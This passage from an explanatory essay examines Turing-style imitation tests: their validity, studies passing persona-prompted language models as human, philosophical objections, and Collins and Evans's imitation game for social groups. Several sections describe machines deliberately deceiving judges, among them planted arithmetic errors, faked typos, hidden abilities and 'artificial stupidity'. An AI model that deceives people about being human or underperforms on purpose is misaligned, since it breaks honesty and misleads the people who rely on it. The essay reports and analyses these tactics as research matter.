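# Turing-Style Tests as Comparative Probes: What They Measure and What Confounds Them

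## What is a Turing-style test, and what would make it valid?

In a Turing-style test, a judge exchanges typed messages with unseen respondents and then decides who is genuine and who is an imitator. In the best-known version, the genuine respondent is a person and the imitator is a computer program. The name comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, whose 1950 description of such a game led to many related experiments. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* even counts the CAPTCHA, the small puzzle a website uses to check that a visitor is human, among "Turing-style tests", though in that case the judge is a machine.

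Most people have treated the game as a test of intelligence, reasoning that if judges cannot tell the program from the person, the program must have something like a mind. Some researchers now use the game to measure how credibly an imitator passes as a member of some group. Either way, they count judges' mistakes to infer something that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have worked on that kind of inference since the 1950s, and their tools fit this case fairly well.

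### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question of whether machines can think. Turing thought it would be absurd to answer this by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", since that would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced the question with one based on a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a judge, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the judge guess wrong, while the woman tries to help the judge. Their answers are typewritten so that the judge can't identify them by voice. If the judge asks about hair, the man may reply that his is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman can protest that she is the real woman, but this helps her little because the man can type the same thing.

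Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as in the game between a man and a woman. This first version of the test compares two error rates, and the benchmark is how well men deceive judges about their sex. A few pages later, Turing restated the game with a man in the woman's part. In the version most people know, the players' sex is irrelevant, and the judge questions a person and a machine and says which is the machine.

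Typed answers hide the players' voices, but Turing also wanted them to separate physical from intellectual capacities fairly sharply, so that a machine would not be penalized for lacking skin or good looks. He wanted the judge to be free to raise almost any subject, and his sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The answer to the sum comes after half a minute and is off by a hundred. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. The test therefore rewards a machine for imitating human weaknesses as well as strengths.

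Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about a billion bits (125 megabytes) of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Later writers often treated this prediction as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* distinguishes the prediction, which fixes the percentage, the time allowed and the number of exchanges, from the test itself, where all three can be adjusted.

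If 30% has no special standing, chance is the obvious alternative threshold. Shieber (2004) explains that a judge who guesses blindly is right half the time, so one game is not enough. The experimenter has to run many games and see whether judges do better than guessing. If they don't, the machine has passed.

### One hidden respondent or two

Turing's game has three parties, but many later experiments have only two, a judge and a single respondent who may be a person or a machine. Turing mentioned this form in passing, comparing the game "with the player B omitted" to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it by rote. Experimenters like the two-party form because it is easier to run and because an unusually lively or dull second respondent can't skew the result.

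The judge's task differs between the two forms. With two respondents, the judge compares two conversations and must label exactly one of them "human", so an unconvincing machine can still win if the person is less convincing. With one respondent, the judge can compare the answers only with their own idea of how people and machines write, which changes over time. In the two-party test that Jones and Bergen (2024) report in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges identified real people as human only 67% of the time. They suggest that people were easy to recognise while AI systems were poor, and that judges start to mistake people for machines as their opinion of machines improves.

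Another factor is the base rate, meaning the share of respondents who are human. In the three-party form it is always one in two, as the judge knows, but in the two-party form the experimenter chooses it. Of the 402 games that Jones and Bergen ran, only 101 had a human respondent. The rest were split roughly equally among GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two AI systems from OpenAI, and ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s. The instructions told judges that they would meet either a human or an AI, which could lead them to assume even odds. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. Combined with the 67% for real people, these figures imply that judges answered "human" in about 48% of all games, almost twice as often as a human was there. A judge who answered "AI" every time would have been right in three games out of four.

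A figure of 50% means different things in two-party and three-party tests. Over many three-party games, a judge who cannot tell person from machine will pick the machine as the human about half the time, but in a two-party test the same judge can produce any figure, depending on how readily he or she says "human". It is safer to compare how often the same pool of judges labels machines and people as human. In the 2024 results, GPT-4's 54% did not differ reliably from 50%, and on that ground Jones and Bergen declared a pass. But judges labelled people as human reliably more often than they did GPT-4. Whether GPT-4 was indistinguishable from a human therefore depends on which comparison one uses.

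The same two researchers have since run the three-party form. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports that three current systems won at least half of their games "when suitably prompted".

A large language model, the kind of program behind GPT-4 and today's chatbots, learns statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The prompt is the text it receives before it replies, which can include instructions and background facts as well as the conversation so far. A persona prompt tells the model what sort of person to pretend to be. Jones and Bergen's 2024 persona prompt described a young, slightly sassy person who types in lower case, spells badly, is poor at maths and isn't taking the game very seriously. It also supplied recent news. Separate software delayed each message by about a third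 of a second per character to imitate typing. The judge in such an experiment interacts with a combination of model, prompt and timed delay, and it isn't obvious which of them accounts for a good score.

### What the score stands for

Shieber begins by asking how you tell whether something is a metre long. You hold it against a metre stick and see whether the lengths match. The Turing test works the same way, with a person as the standard. But people don't agree that talking like a person is what makes something intelligent, whereas everyone agrees that a metre is defined by its length.

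Psychologists face this difficulty whenever they test for something they cannot see, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. The classic treatment, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute its users say it measures. For example, if a teacher reviews the errors on a school mathematics test and finds that many pupils misread the questions, a low score is no longer good evidence of weak mathematical ability, even though the marking has not changed.

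No perfect measure of the attribute exists to check a test against, so the tester has to validate the score indirectly, by spelling out what else should be true if it means what it should. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and they took mercury thermometers seriously because the readings roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved steadier than touch, and physicists found a theory that explained why, so nobody now checks a thermometer by hand. Turing-style tests still rely on human impressions as the measure, and may always have to.

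Some indirect checks of validity also apply to Turing-style tests. If theory predicts a difference between two groups, the test should show it. ELIZA provides this check in the 2024 experiment, because a test in which judges could not identify a sixty-year-old chatbot would be too insensitive to be informative about GPT-4. Another check, which Cronbach and Meehl attribute to the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, is the effect of coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's score and schoolwork, the result does not count against the test, but if it improves only the score, the test was a poor measure of intellectual functioning. A persona prompt seems much like coaching, since an instruction to misspell words may help a model pass as human without making it more capable.

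People also have to agree on what the construct is. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in the second sense will persuade the first psychologist that it does not measure aggressiveness. Much of the disagreement about Turing's test looks similar, with people meaning different things by "intelligence".

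### How a score can mislead

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) classifies threats to validity. He starts from the premise that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so the same test can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

A test score sometimes reflects something the test isn't meant to measure. A test of subject knowledge that requires strong reading skills underrates poor readers who know the subject, and a reading test based on a famous passage favours people who have already read it. In a typed conversation, speed can have this effect, since an instant reply would expose a program whatever it said. Jones and Bergen therefore delayed the machines' messages and made judges wait about as long for a machine as for a person before the game began. Spelling and grammar mistakes work in the machine's favour, since judges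 often gave them as a reason for deciding that they had met a human, and the prompt had asked for such mistakes.

A score can also miss part of the construct. An examiner normally chooses questions to cover a subject, but the judge in a Turing-style test makes them up on the spot, in a few minutes. Jones and Bergen found that 36% of their judges made small talk about personal details or daily activities, while 13% tried questions of knowledge or reasoning. Their interface also capped every message at 300 characters. Turing's game could in principle range from sonnets to chess, but in practice the conversation may not get beyond small talk.

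The same score may also mean different things in different groups. Messick treats this as an open empirical question for every test, to be asked again for each new population and setting. It is pressing for Turing-style tests because the judges are part of the measuring instrument. Older judges were less accurate in the 2024 experiment, so judges of a different age might have given the same program a different score. Judges also learn, and Shieber reports an argument by the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford that people now easily unmask programs like ELIZA that would have convinced them twenty-five years earlier. Cronbach and Meehl give an early example of the same problem in tests of "empathy", which scored people on how well they predicted a stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the test-taker saw people in general,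 so they could not count as evidence of insight into any particular person.

AI researchers have begun to apply these ideas to their own tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a task and a scoring rule that together represent some ability. Most of the articles defined the ability they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Turing-style tests are therefore not the only tests that rest on an unexamined construct, though they differ from most benchmarks in letting untrained people write the questions.

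### Two readings of one result

What counts as irrelevant depends on what a test is meant to measure, and Messick admits that this is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a broader test of mathematical power. The same problem arises with the reasons judges gave in 2024, of which 43% concerned linguistic style and 10% concerned knowledge and reasoning. These figures are a problem for anyone who uses the test to decide whether a machine is intelligent, because the score seems to depend largely on tone and punctuation. That use also requires a pass mark and an argument for inferring a mind from indistinguishable conversation.

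The other reading treats the test as a comparative probe of credible membership, meaning whether members of a social group accept the imitator as one of them based on what it says. Tone and phrasing are therefore a legitimate part of what the researcher measures. The test has no general pass mark and only shows differences between groups, models or judges. Turing's parlour game, in which a man tried to pass as a woman, was already somewhat like this. Researchers who adopt the comparative reading don't have to infer a mind from conversation, but they rely much more on the assumption that a score means the same thing everywhere. If judges from one group ask sharper questions than judges from another, a gap between the two scores may have nothing to do with the imitator.

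## Does passing show that a machine is intelligent?

The argument that a machine which passes Turing's test is intelligent has four steps:

1. After many rounds of free questioning, judges cannot tell the machine from the person.
2. People can talk about almost anything, so judges can use conversation to probe almost any mental ability, and a serious gap in the machine's abilities would have come to light.
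3. The person is intelligent.
4. We therefore have no ground for calling the person intelligent and the machine not.

"Intelligent" here means roughly "able to think". Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, distinguishes this from the sense we use when we call one person more intelligent than another. The argument treats passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that fails because it refuses, on moral grounds, to lie about being a machine.

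Whether the argument persuades you may depend on what you think intelligence is. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) contrasts having a cold with being fluent in Italian. A boy who wants to miss school can fake a cold by coughing and staying in bed, because a real cold involves a germ as well as symptoms. But someone who has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian can't have been faking fluency, since being fluent is just being able to talk like that. Defenders of the test think intelligence is like fluency, while critics think it requires something beyond the behavior, as a cold does, though they disagree about what that is.

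### A machine that looks up its answers

Block, a critic of the test, begins by making it as strong as he can. He distrusts human judges because they might reject an intelligent machine whose style of thought seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA searched each message for key words such as "father" and sent back a stock question about them, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore leaves the judge out. He supposes that we have some independent way to tell which replies are sensible, and asks whether anything that can reply sensibly to every possible remark must be intelligent.

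Block argues that it does not, using an imaginary machine. As Shieber describes it, the machine stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. The replies are those that a person called Aunt Bertha would have given. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds it in the store, sends the reply and moves to the part of the store that covers what the judge might type next. It would pass any test of an hour or less. But the intelligence in the replies is Aunt Bertha's, and the machine only relays it, much as the teleprinter does for the human respondent. If Block is right, even a perfect record in conversation does not guarantee intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

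Shieber concedes that such a machine is conceivable, so passing does not logically imply intelligence. But he argues that a pass can still be overwhelming evidence against this kind of trick. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which repeated exchanges convince a questioner of a claim, with a small, known chance of error. Suppose a prover claims that two huge networks of points and lines differ in structure, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The questioner secretly picks one network, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which it was. If the claim is true, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

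Shieber treats a series of Turing tests as similar evidence of a general capacity. Let us say that a machine lacks this capacity if it would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If an experimenter draws *k* conversations at random, the probability that such a machine replies sensibly in more than three quarters of them is less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

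That deals with luck but not with the Aunt Bertha machine, which really does have the capacity. Shieber's objection to this machine is that it would need too much storage. It must hold replies for every possible conversation, and their number grows exponentially with length. He estimates that the universe can hold at most 10^200 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, has more possible versions than the universe could store. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a conversation of about 800 words would exceed the limit.

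I find no reason to doubt the general result, that nothing physically possible passes a long, unrestricted test by looking up complete conversations.

 

Shieber claims only that Block's objection fails, and allows that some other argument against the test might succeed. His calculation assumes that the experimenter samples from all possible conversations, whereas real judges mostly make small talk. He warns about the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well and so learns nothing about its general capacity. A judge who keeps to small talk out of habit likewise learns little about that capacity.

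Other philosophers have accepted weaker evidence. James Moor treated a pass as good inductive evidence of thinking. Douglas Stalker replied that the machine's success is better explained by its following a computational procedure. Shieber doubts that anyone can rank such explanations without assuming the answer. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, apply Moor's idea to tests of whether machines understand language. They add that testers must say which ability they are testing, under what conditions, and why the score is evidence of it. The inductive reading therefore needs the same argument for validity as any psychological test.

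### A test for seagulls

The psychologist Robert French accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he objects that the test detects only one kind of intelligence. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there try to define flight and fail, since a pebble also moves through the air and a balloon also stays up. They settle on a Seagull Test, in which they follow a seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, run any experiment they like, and certify the machine if they can never tell which is which. Pebbles and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. French thinks Turing's test covers only thinking the way humans think, just as the Seagull Test covers only flying the way Nordic seagulls fly.

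Turing claimed only that passing is sufficient for intelligence, so this does not refute him. But French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that a sufficient condition may be useless. He compares the test to a rule that certifies people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but the rule will never identify a strong person because no one can lift the rock.

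French expects machines to fail because of what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", so a judge could time both respondents on such pairs. The judge could also ask them to rate, out of ten, "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear or for a glamorous film star, or dry leaves as hiding places. Anyone who hid in piles of leaves as a child will make the connection, though it isn't in any dictionary. Before the test, the judge puts a long list of such questions to a sample of people from the same population as the human respondent. The judge then identifies the person as the respondent whose answers are closer to the sample's.

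Some of the questions depend on bodily experience. French suggests rating the smell of a hospital corridor, or pressing the hands together with the middle fingers folded down and reporting which fingers cannot be separated (the ring fingers). He admits that intelligent people from other cultures, or with certain disabilities, would fail such a test too.

French predicted that no machine could pass without living a human life, but language models given a persona prompt now pass with ordinary judges. Those judges did not compare the replies with a list of polled human answers, as French proposed. French also relied on the difficulty of programming all these associations by hand, whereas language models learn associations from text written by people who have smelt bread and hidden in leaves. Short chats do not show whether a model's answers would match the polled sample closely enough to pass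 French's test.

His objection matters most when people use the scores to rank machines. If failing the test proves nothing about a machine's intelligence, neither does a low win rate. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier report on their three-party games, Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, without a persona prompt, as the human about as often as they picked ELIZA, yet few people would conclude that the two are equally intelligent.

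### What are the judges failing to detect?

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argue that Turing designed an experiment whose hoped-for result is finding no difference. Psychology students learn early to avoid this mistake, because a more careful search might have found one. If judges can't tell the machine from a person, either the machine is intelligent or the judges did not ask sufficiently telling questions. Hayes and Ford take an example from the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that adult American women use more colour words than men do, saying "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A judge who doesn't know this may fail to catch a man posing as a woman. Since researchers can always discover more such signs, no judge can be sure of having looked hard enough.

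Judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party games usually told the person from ELIZA, so they were not just guessing, but they might still have missed subtler failings in the better machines.

Hayes and Ford also ask what the test detects. One candidate is "human conversational competence", but they can find no account of it except as whatever lets someone pass the test. Not all humans have this competence, either. In the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed and informative paragraphs.

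A machine must also deceive to win. It must hide any talent that people lack, and because the judge will call exactly one respondent human, it must make the real person look like the machine. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford say passing calls for an "artificial con artist", and compare it to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Damassino (2019), in *The Questioning Turing Test*, calls a related trick "artificial stupidity", in which the machine is evasive and unhelpful in a human-sounding way. A judge who looks only for humanlikeness has no reason to mark down a wrong answer that a person might have given.

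Hayes and Ford's criticism that the game can measure only complete success looks too strong today. They reasoned that a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of his remarks would almost always lose, but experimenters have since recorded win rates at many levels. The game therefore does produce a scale, though it is hard to say what the scale measures.

### Comparing two impostors

The philosopher Susan Sterrett thinks that many of these objections apply to only one of the two tests in Turing's paper. Sterrett (2000) argues in *Turing's two tests for intelligence* that Turing was wrong to treat the two tests as equivalent. She prefers the first, which compares how often a man and a machine succeed in posing as a woman. No judge compares the man directly with the machine.

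In a later paper, *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, Sterrett uses an old television show, *To Tell the Truth*, to explain the skill involved. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, for example a professional sponge diver, and a panel questioned them. When a panellist pressed one impostor to name dangerous sea creatures, he offered sharks and barracuda, "but nothing really". Three of the four panellists voted for him. He had to judge what the panellists would accept, but he didn't need to know much about diving because they were not experts either. Sterrett argues that good impostors have to notice their habitual reply, suppress it and invent a better one. Posing as the other sex demands this because people learn gendered ways of speaking so early, but she thinks impersonations based on other parts of life might work as well.

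Sterrett's comparison has clear advantages. Both the man and the machine have to pretend, so the machine no longer competes with someone who can be himself. The machine can also outperform the man, for example by succeeding in 3% of its rounds when he succeeds in 1% of his, even though judges catch both nearly every time. A more skilled judge makes the task harder for both impostors, so Sterrett concludes that the comparison controls for the judge's skill.

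That conclusion holds only if a judge's questions are equally hard on both impostors. Questions about colour words may expose the man but not a machine that has learnt them from books, while questions about the smell of fried garlic may expose the machine but not the man, who has smelt it. French's objection therefore still applies, since the man shares a human body and upbringing with the woman he imitates. Block's objection also applies, because a machine stocked with a woman's replies would do very well.

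Sterrett counts hiding one's abilities as part of what the test is meant to measure. That seems fair if intelligence includes knowing how one comes across. But then it matters whether the machine does the thinking itself, and a persona prompt supplies much of it. Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt makes a real difference, because programmers also wrote ELIZA's replies and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They are right if the question is only whether a system can deceive people. For Sterrett's purpose, though, the prompt matters, because a machine that works out for itself which replies would give it away has done something that a machine following instructions has not.

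### Is intelligence partly up to the observer?

Although the judge's fallibility has so far counted against the test, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot holds that the judge's reaction belongs in it. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends on "our own state of mind and training" as well as on the thing itself. Sugawara and Tsugita explain that Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, as colour does on accounts on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On this view, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted imitation game.

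This explains why Turing asked how often the judge goes wrong instead of setting the machine a series of problems. Proudfoot also restricts the criterion to the actual world, so Block's machine, which is merely conceivable, is not a counterexample.

But judges in these experiments say which respondent appears human, which can differ from which one appears intelligent. Jones and Bergen found that many of the judges who chose ELIZA did so because it was unlike their idea of an AI. One remarked on its sarcasm, and another did not think an AI would be so rude. These judges were responding to something in the conversation, but hardly to intelligence. Sugawara and Tsugita, who are inclined to accept Proudfoot's view of intelligence, doubt for other reasons that the imitation game is a good test of it. Judges also learn, so it is not obvious which generation's average judge the criterion should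 follow.

### Seeming human and being able

Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. They suggest that in 1950 intelligence may have looked like the biggest obstacle to seeming human, which would explain why Turing used humanlikeness to test for intelligence. Computers have since become very good at arithmetic and chess, and people now look for other signs of humanity. Judges in the three-party games most often explained their choice by linguistic style (27%) or by how the interaction went (23%). Verdicts that identified the person by something he or she did not know were among the most accurate.

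Judges do not recognise people by their intelligence, so a machine can match an intelligent person in everything the judge notices without matching that person's intelligence. A machine can also be more capable than the person and have to hide this to pass. According to the persona prompt, for example, the model did not have "expansive world knowledge" and should not pretend to.

Jones and Bergen argue that tricks such as odd spelling and slang could not alone have won the three-party game for the models, because a model has to seem more human than a particular real person. The model had to follow the conversation and give replies that fitted it. Still, if the person writes stiffly, a little slang could help the model a lot.

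Ability and humanlikeness have diverged much further since then. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major open problems. No ordinary human respondent could do that during a chat. A machine that showed this ability would reveal that it isn't human, so it has to hide the ability to pass, and the judge can't tell whether the machine has it. Conversely, some judges take ELIZA for a person, even though the program has very little ability.

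The medallists also say that solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding, so a proof does not settle whether the machine thinks. But a proof is much better evidence of mathematical ability than convincingly imitating a nineteen-year-old who likes video games.

One remedy is to score ability separately from seeming human. In Damassino's version of the test, the hidden respondent questions the judge to solve a puzzle, such as which famous person the judge has in mind. The respondent gets separate marks for seeming human, for finding the answer and for needing few questions. Sterrett would drop the mark for seeming human, which leaves a fair contest in asking questions but no imitation game. By 2012, French had also lost interest in imitation, and recommended computers that interact with people over computers that imitate them (French 2012, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*).

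### The case for a harder test

Someone who thinks that passing shows intelligence can accept most of these points about five-minute games with untrained judges, and reply that the test needs better judges and more time. Shieber quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that the test as Turing conceived it was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". Jones and Bergen themselves propose longer tests, expert judges and incentives. A harder test could have conversations that last for days and judges who are paid for correct verdicts, including specialists in several fields and people who know how language models work. The judges could teach both respondents something new, return to it the next day, ask for reasons and question the weak ones.

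In the 2025 experiment, the median game had eight messages, and the persona prompt asked the model to keep most of its messages under 30 characters. Many of those conversations may have been shorter than the 670 characters that Shieber's argument requires. Conversations over several days would be far longer and would let judges cover many more subjects, so brief, evasive replies would be of little use.

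Block gives a reason to take a pass in this harder test seriously. A good actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any, but it is difficult to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, whatever anyone asked it. Block's own example of such a system was a machine with stored replies, but if Shieber is right, nobody could build one. Anyone who denied that a machine that passed was intelligent would then have to describe some other mechanism that could produce such replies without intelligence. This is a strong argument that intelligence is the best explanation for a pass, but it is not proof.

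Using expert judges also helps only with machines that pass. Experts would be better at spotting traits unrelated to intelligence, such as an odd opinion about the smell of a hospital corridor, so they would fail more machines that are intelligent. Block considered telling judges to ignore such traits and decide only whether each respondent is as intelligent as an average person. He rejected this change because the test would then define intelligence by the judges' opinions about it, and judges who distrust a machine-like style of thought could still mark an intelligent machine down for it.

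## How can the same game measure membership of a social group?

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, went back to Turing's parlour game, with people in both hidden roles, and turned it into a research method. They have members of one social group pose as members of another, for example sighted people as blind people. The imitators' success measures how well their group understands the group they are imitating.

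Collins had tried something similar in the late 1980s, but failed to show that women are better than men at catching men who pose as women. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, attribute the failure to a crude design and to the likelihood that men and women imitate each other quite well, which leaves little difference to find. They started their main series of experiments in 2004, once they had a theory of what the game might measure.

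### What people can learn by talking

The theory starts from tacit knowledge, which people have without being able to put it fully into words. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, give the example of knowing how close to walk to other people on a crowded pavement and on an empty one. People learn this through socialisation, which means spending time with others who already know it, rather than from a rule book. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, thinks the same is true of speaking English and doing physics, and he counts both as expertise.

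Collins distinguishes two kinds of specialist expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, such as building a detector. People with interactional expertise are fluent in the language specialists use among themselves and can make sound technical judgements in it, even if they have never done the work. Managers of large scientific projects and peer reviewers depend on interactional expertise. Even a working physicist practises only one or two specialisms and knows the rest of the field largely through talk.

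Collins acquired his own interactional expertise from physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to about the level they needed, so the longer detectors would be sensitive enough. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power-recycling", a set-up that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up might add noise, though he considered that a hard, boring engineering problem. Collins had never built either instrument, but he could spot a weakness in Barish's argument.

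The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that anyone could get this far without the right kind of body and practice. He thought a talking lion would have no concept of a chair, because a lion's knees do not bend as ours do. Collins replied that a talking lion cub raised by people would learn to recognise chairs as it learnt the language. The concept exists because most people sit down, but any individual can learn it from the others. Likewise, people can talk about tennis only because somebody plays it, but not every speaker needs to have played.

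Collins and Evans take this to its limit in the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone with the greatest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They offer it as a bold conjecture, and now think it needs modifying because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. It is also hard to test, because a person who fails may have had too little contact with the group, and one who passes may have learnt from more than talk. Other sociologists of expertise are more sceptical. Ribeiro and Lima, to whom Collins (2016) wrote a separate reply, suggest that all deep understanding has to rest on practice.

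### One game from start to finish

To test how well sighted people understand the lives of blind people, researchers can have a blind judge question two respondents, one who is blind and one who is sighted but pretends to be blind. All three sit at computers, and the judge isn't told which respondent is which.

The judge makes up a question and types it. The genuine respondent answers naturally, while the imitator writes what he or she thinks a blind person would say. After reading both answers, the judge records a guess about who is who, with a confidence level and a reason, and then asks the next question. A game usually has six to eight questions and takes about an hour. At the end, the judge gives a final verdict on the whole dialogue, again with a confidence level and a reason. The software lets each player take part in three games at once, as judge in one, genuine respondent in another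 and imitator in the third.

Judges write their own questions, but the researchers encourage them to ask about experiences they think are unique to their group, and to ask for examples, details or reasons. The researchers discourage judges from trying to work out who is lying, because the verdict should depend only on how well each respondent understands the group's way of life. By contrast, judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments with chatbots could decide on any grounds, including spelling.

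Collins and colleagues call the players "proxy researchers". Somebody designing a questionnaire about blindness must first learn something about being blind. In this game the players already have that knowledge, and they decide which topics matter and which answers are plausible. The Cardiff team, mostly native English speakers, could therefore run games in Poland with the help of Polish researchers, who recruited the players, translated the instructions and checked the questions. But the score is also affected by what the players overlook or avoid. If members of a group consider a subject taboo, the judges might never ask about it, and an outsider reading the transcripts would not notice the gap.

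### Four steps for larger samples

A live game needs two members of the target group for every imitator. That is awkward if the group is small or hard to recruit, as minorities often are. For large samples Collins and colleagues therefore divide the game into four steps:

1. Members of both groups play live games. The researchers keep the questions and the genuine respondents' answers, and throw out questions from players who misunderstood the instructions.
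2. About 200 people from the mainstream population go through an online survey as imitators. Each answers one set of questions, so every set gets about ten imitators.
3. Software combines each imitator's answers with the genuine answers to the same questions, which produces about 200 dialogues.
4. About 50 new judges from the target group read eight dialogues each, so every dialogue gets two verdicts.

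The pass rate is calculated only from the verdicts from the fourth step. A rate of 100% means that judges did no better than chance, and 0% means that they were always right.

This makes good use of scarce respondents, because one blind person's answers can be paired with those of ten sighted imitators. But the imitators now answer a fixed list of questions, and nobody can ask them to clarify a vague reply. An untypical genuine respondent also distorts the results more, because their answers appear in about ten dialogues instead of one. The new judges see a whole dialogue at once, so Collins and colleagues do not compare their verdicts with those from live games.

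### Who passes as whom

The best-known result concerns Collins himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field, through an intermediary who hid their identities. Nine other physicists then compared the two sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

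Collins and Evans are open about how much the organisers did to make this possible. The organisers banned mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal ones, such as who had supervised the respondent's PhD. They also edited the dialogues to remove obvious signs of style, so the judges had to concentrate on substance. Collins had already spent most of a decade among these physicists. The result is good evidence that one outsider had learnt to reason about the field in words, but not that physicists would have taken him for a colleague in casual conversation.

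In a comparison of blind and sighted people, blind people scored 86% when they posed as sighted, while sighted people scored 13% when they posed as blind. If these are pass rates in the method's usual sense, and no judge was undecided, then judges identified the sighted imitators more than 90% of the time and the blind imitators about 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

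Collins had predicted a difference in this direction. Neither group has had the other's experience, but blind people have had long practice in the language of sighted people, who talk with them all their lives and constantly mention how things look. Most sighted people seldom hear blind people talk among themselves. By the same reasoning, colour-blind people should do well at passing as people with normal colour vision, and Collins indicates that they did. He and Evans had not really believed the strong interactional hypothesis when they began testing blind people. They were looking for the point at which it failed and were surprised not to find one.

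Psychologists have since reached a similar conclusion with a different method. In *The modified imitation game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) asked blind and sighted people to report their thoughts about crossing a street, once as themselves and once while imitating the other group. New participants then judged whether each report was genuine. They included blind people, sighted people who rarely met anyone blind, and sighted specialists who train blind people to get around. The results supported the claim that people acquire this kind of tacit knowledge by immersion in the group that has it.

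Some pairs of groups are harder to interpret. Collins reports that white people in South Africa understood Black people much better than the other way round, while scholars had argued that the opposite was true in the United States. Since white people are a minority in South Africa, this would fit a rule that smaller groups understand larger ones. It fits less well with the idea that people without power have to study those who have it. Collins suspects that changing power relations play a part but doesn't claim to have an explanation.

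### Active and latent groups

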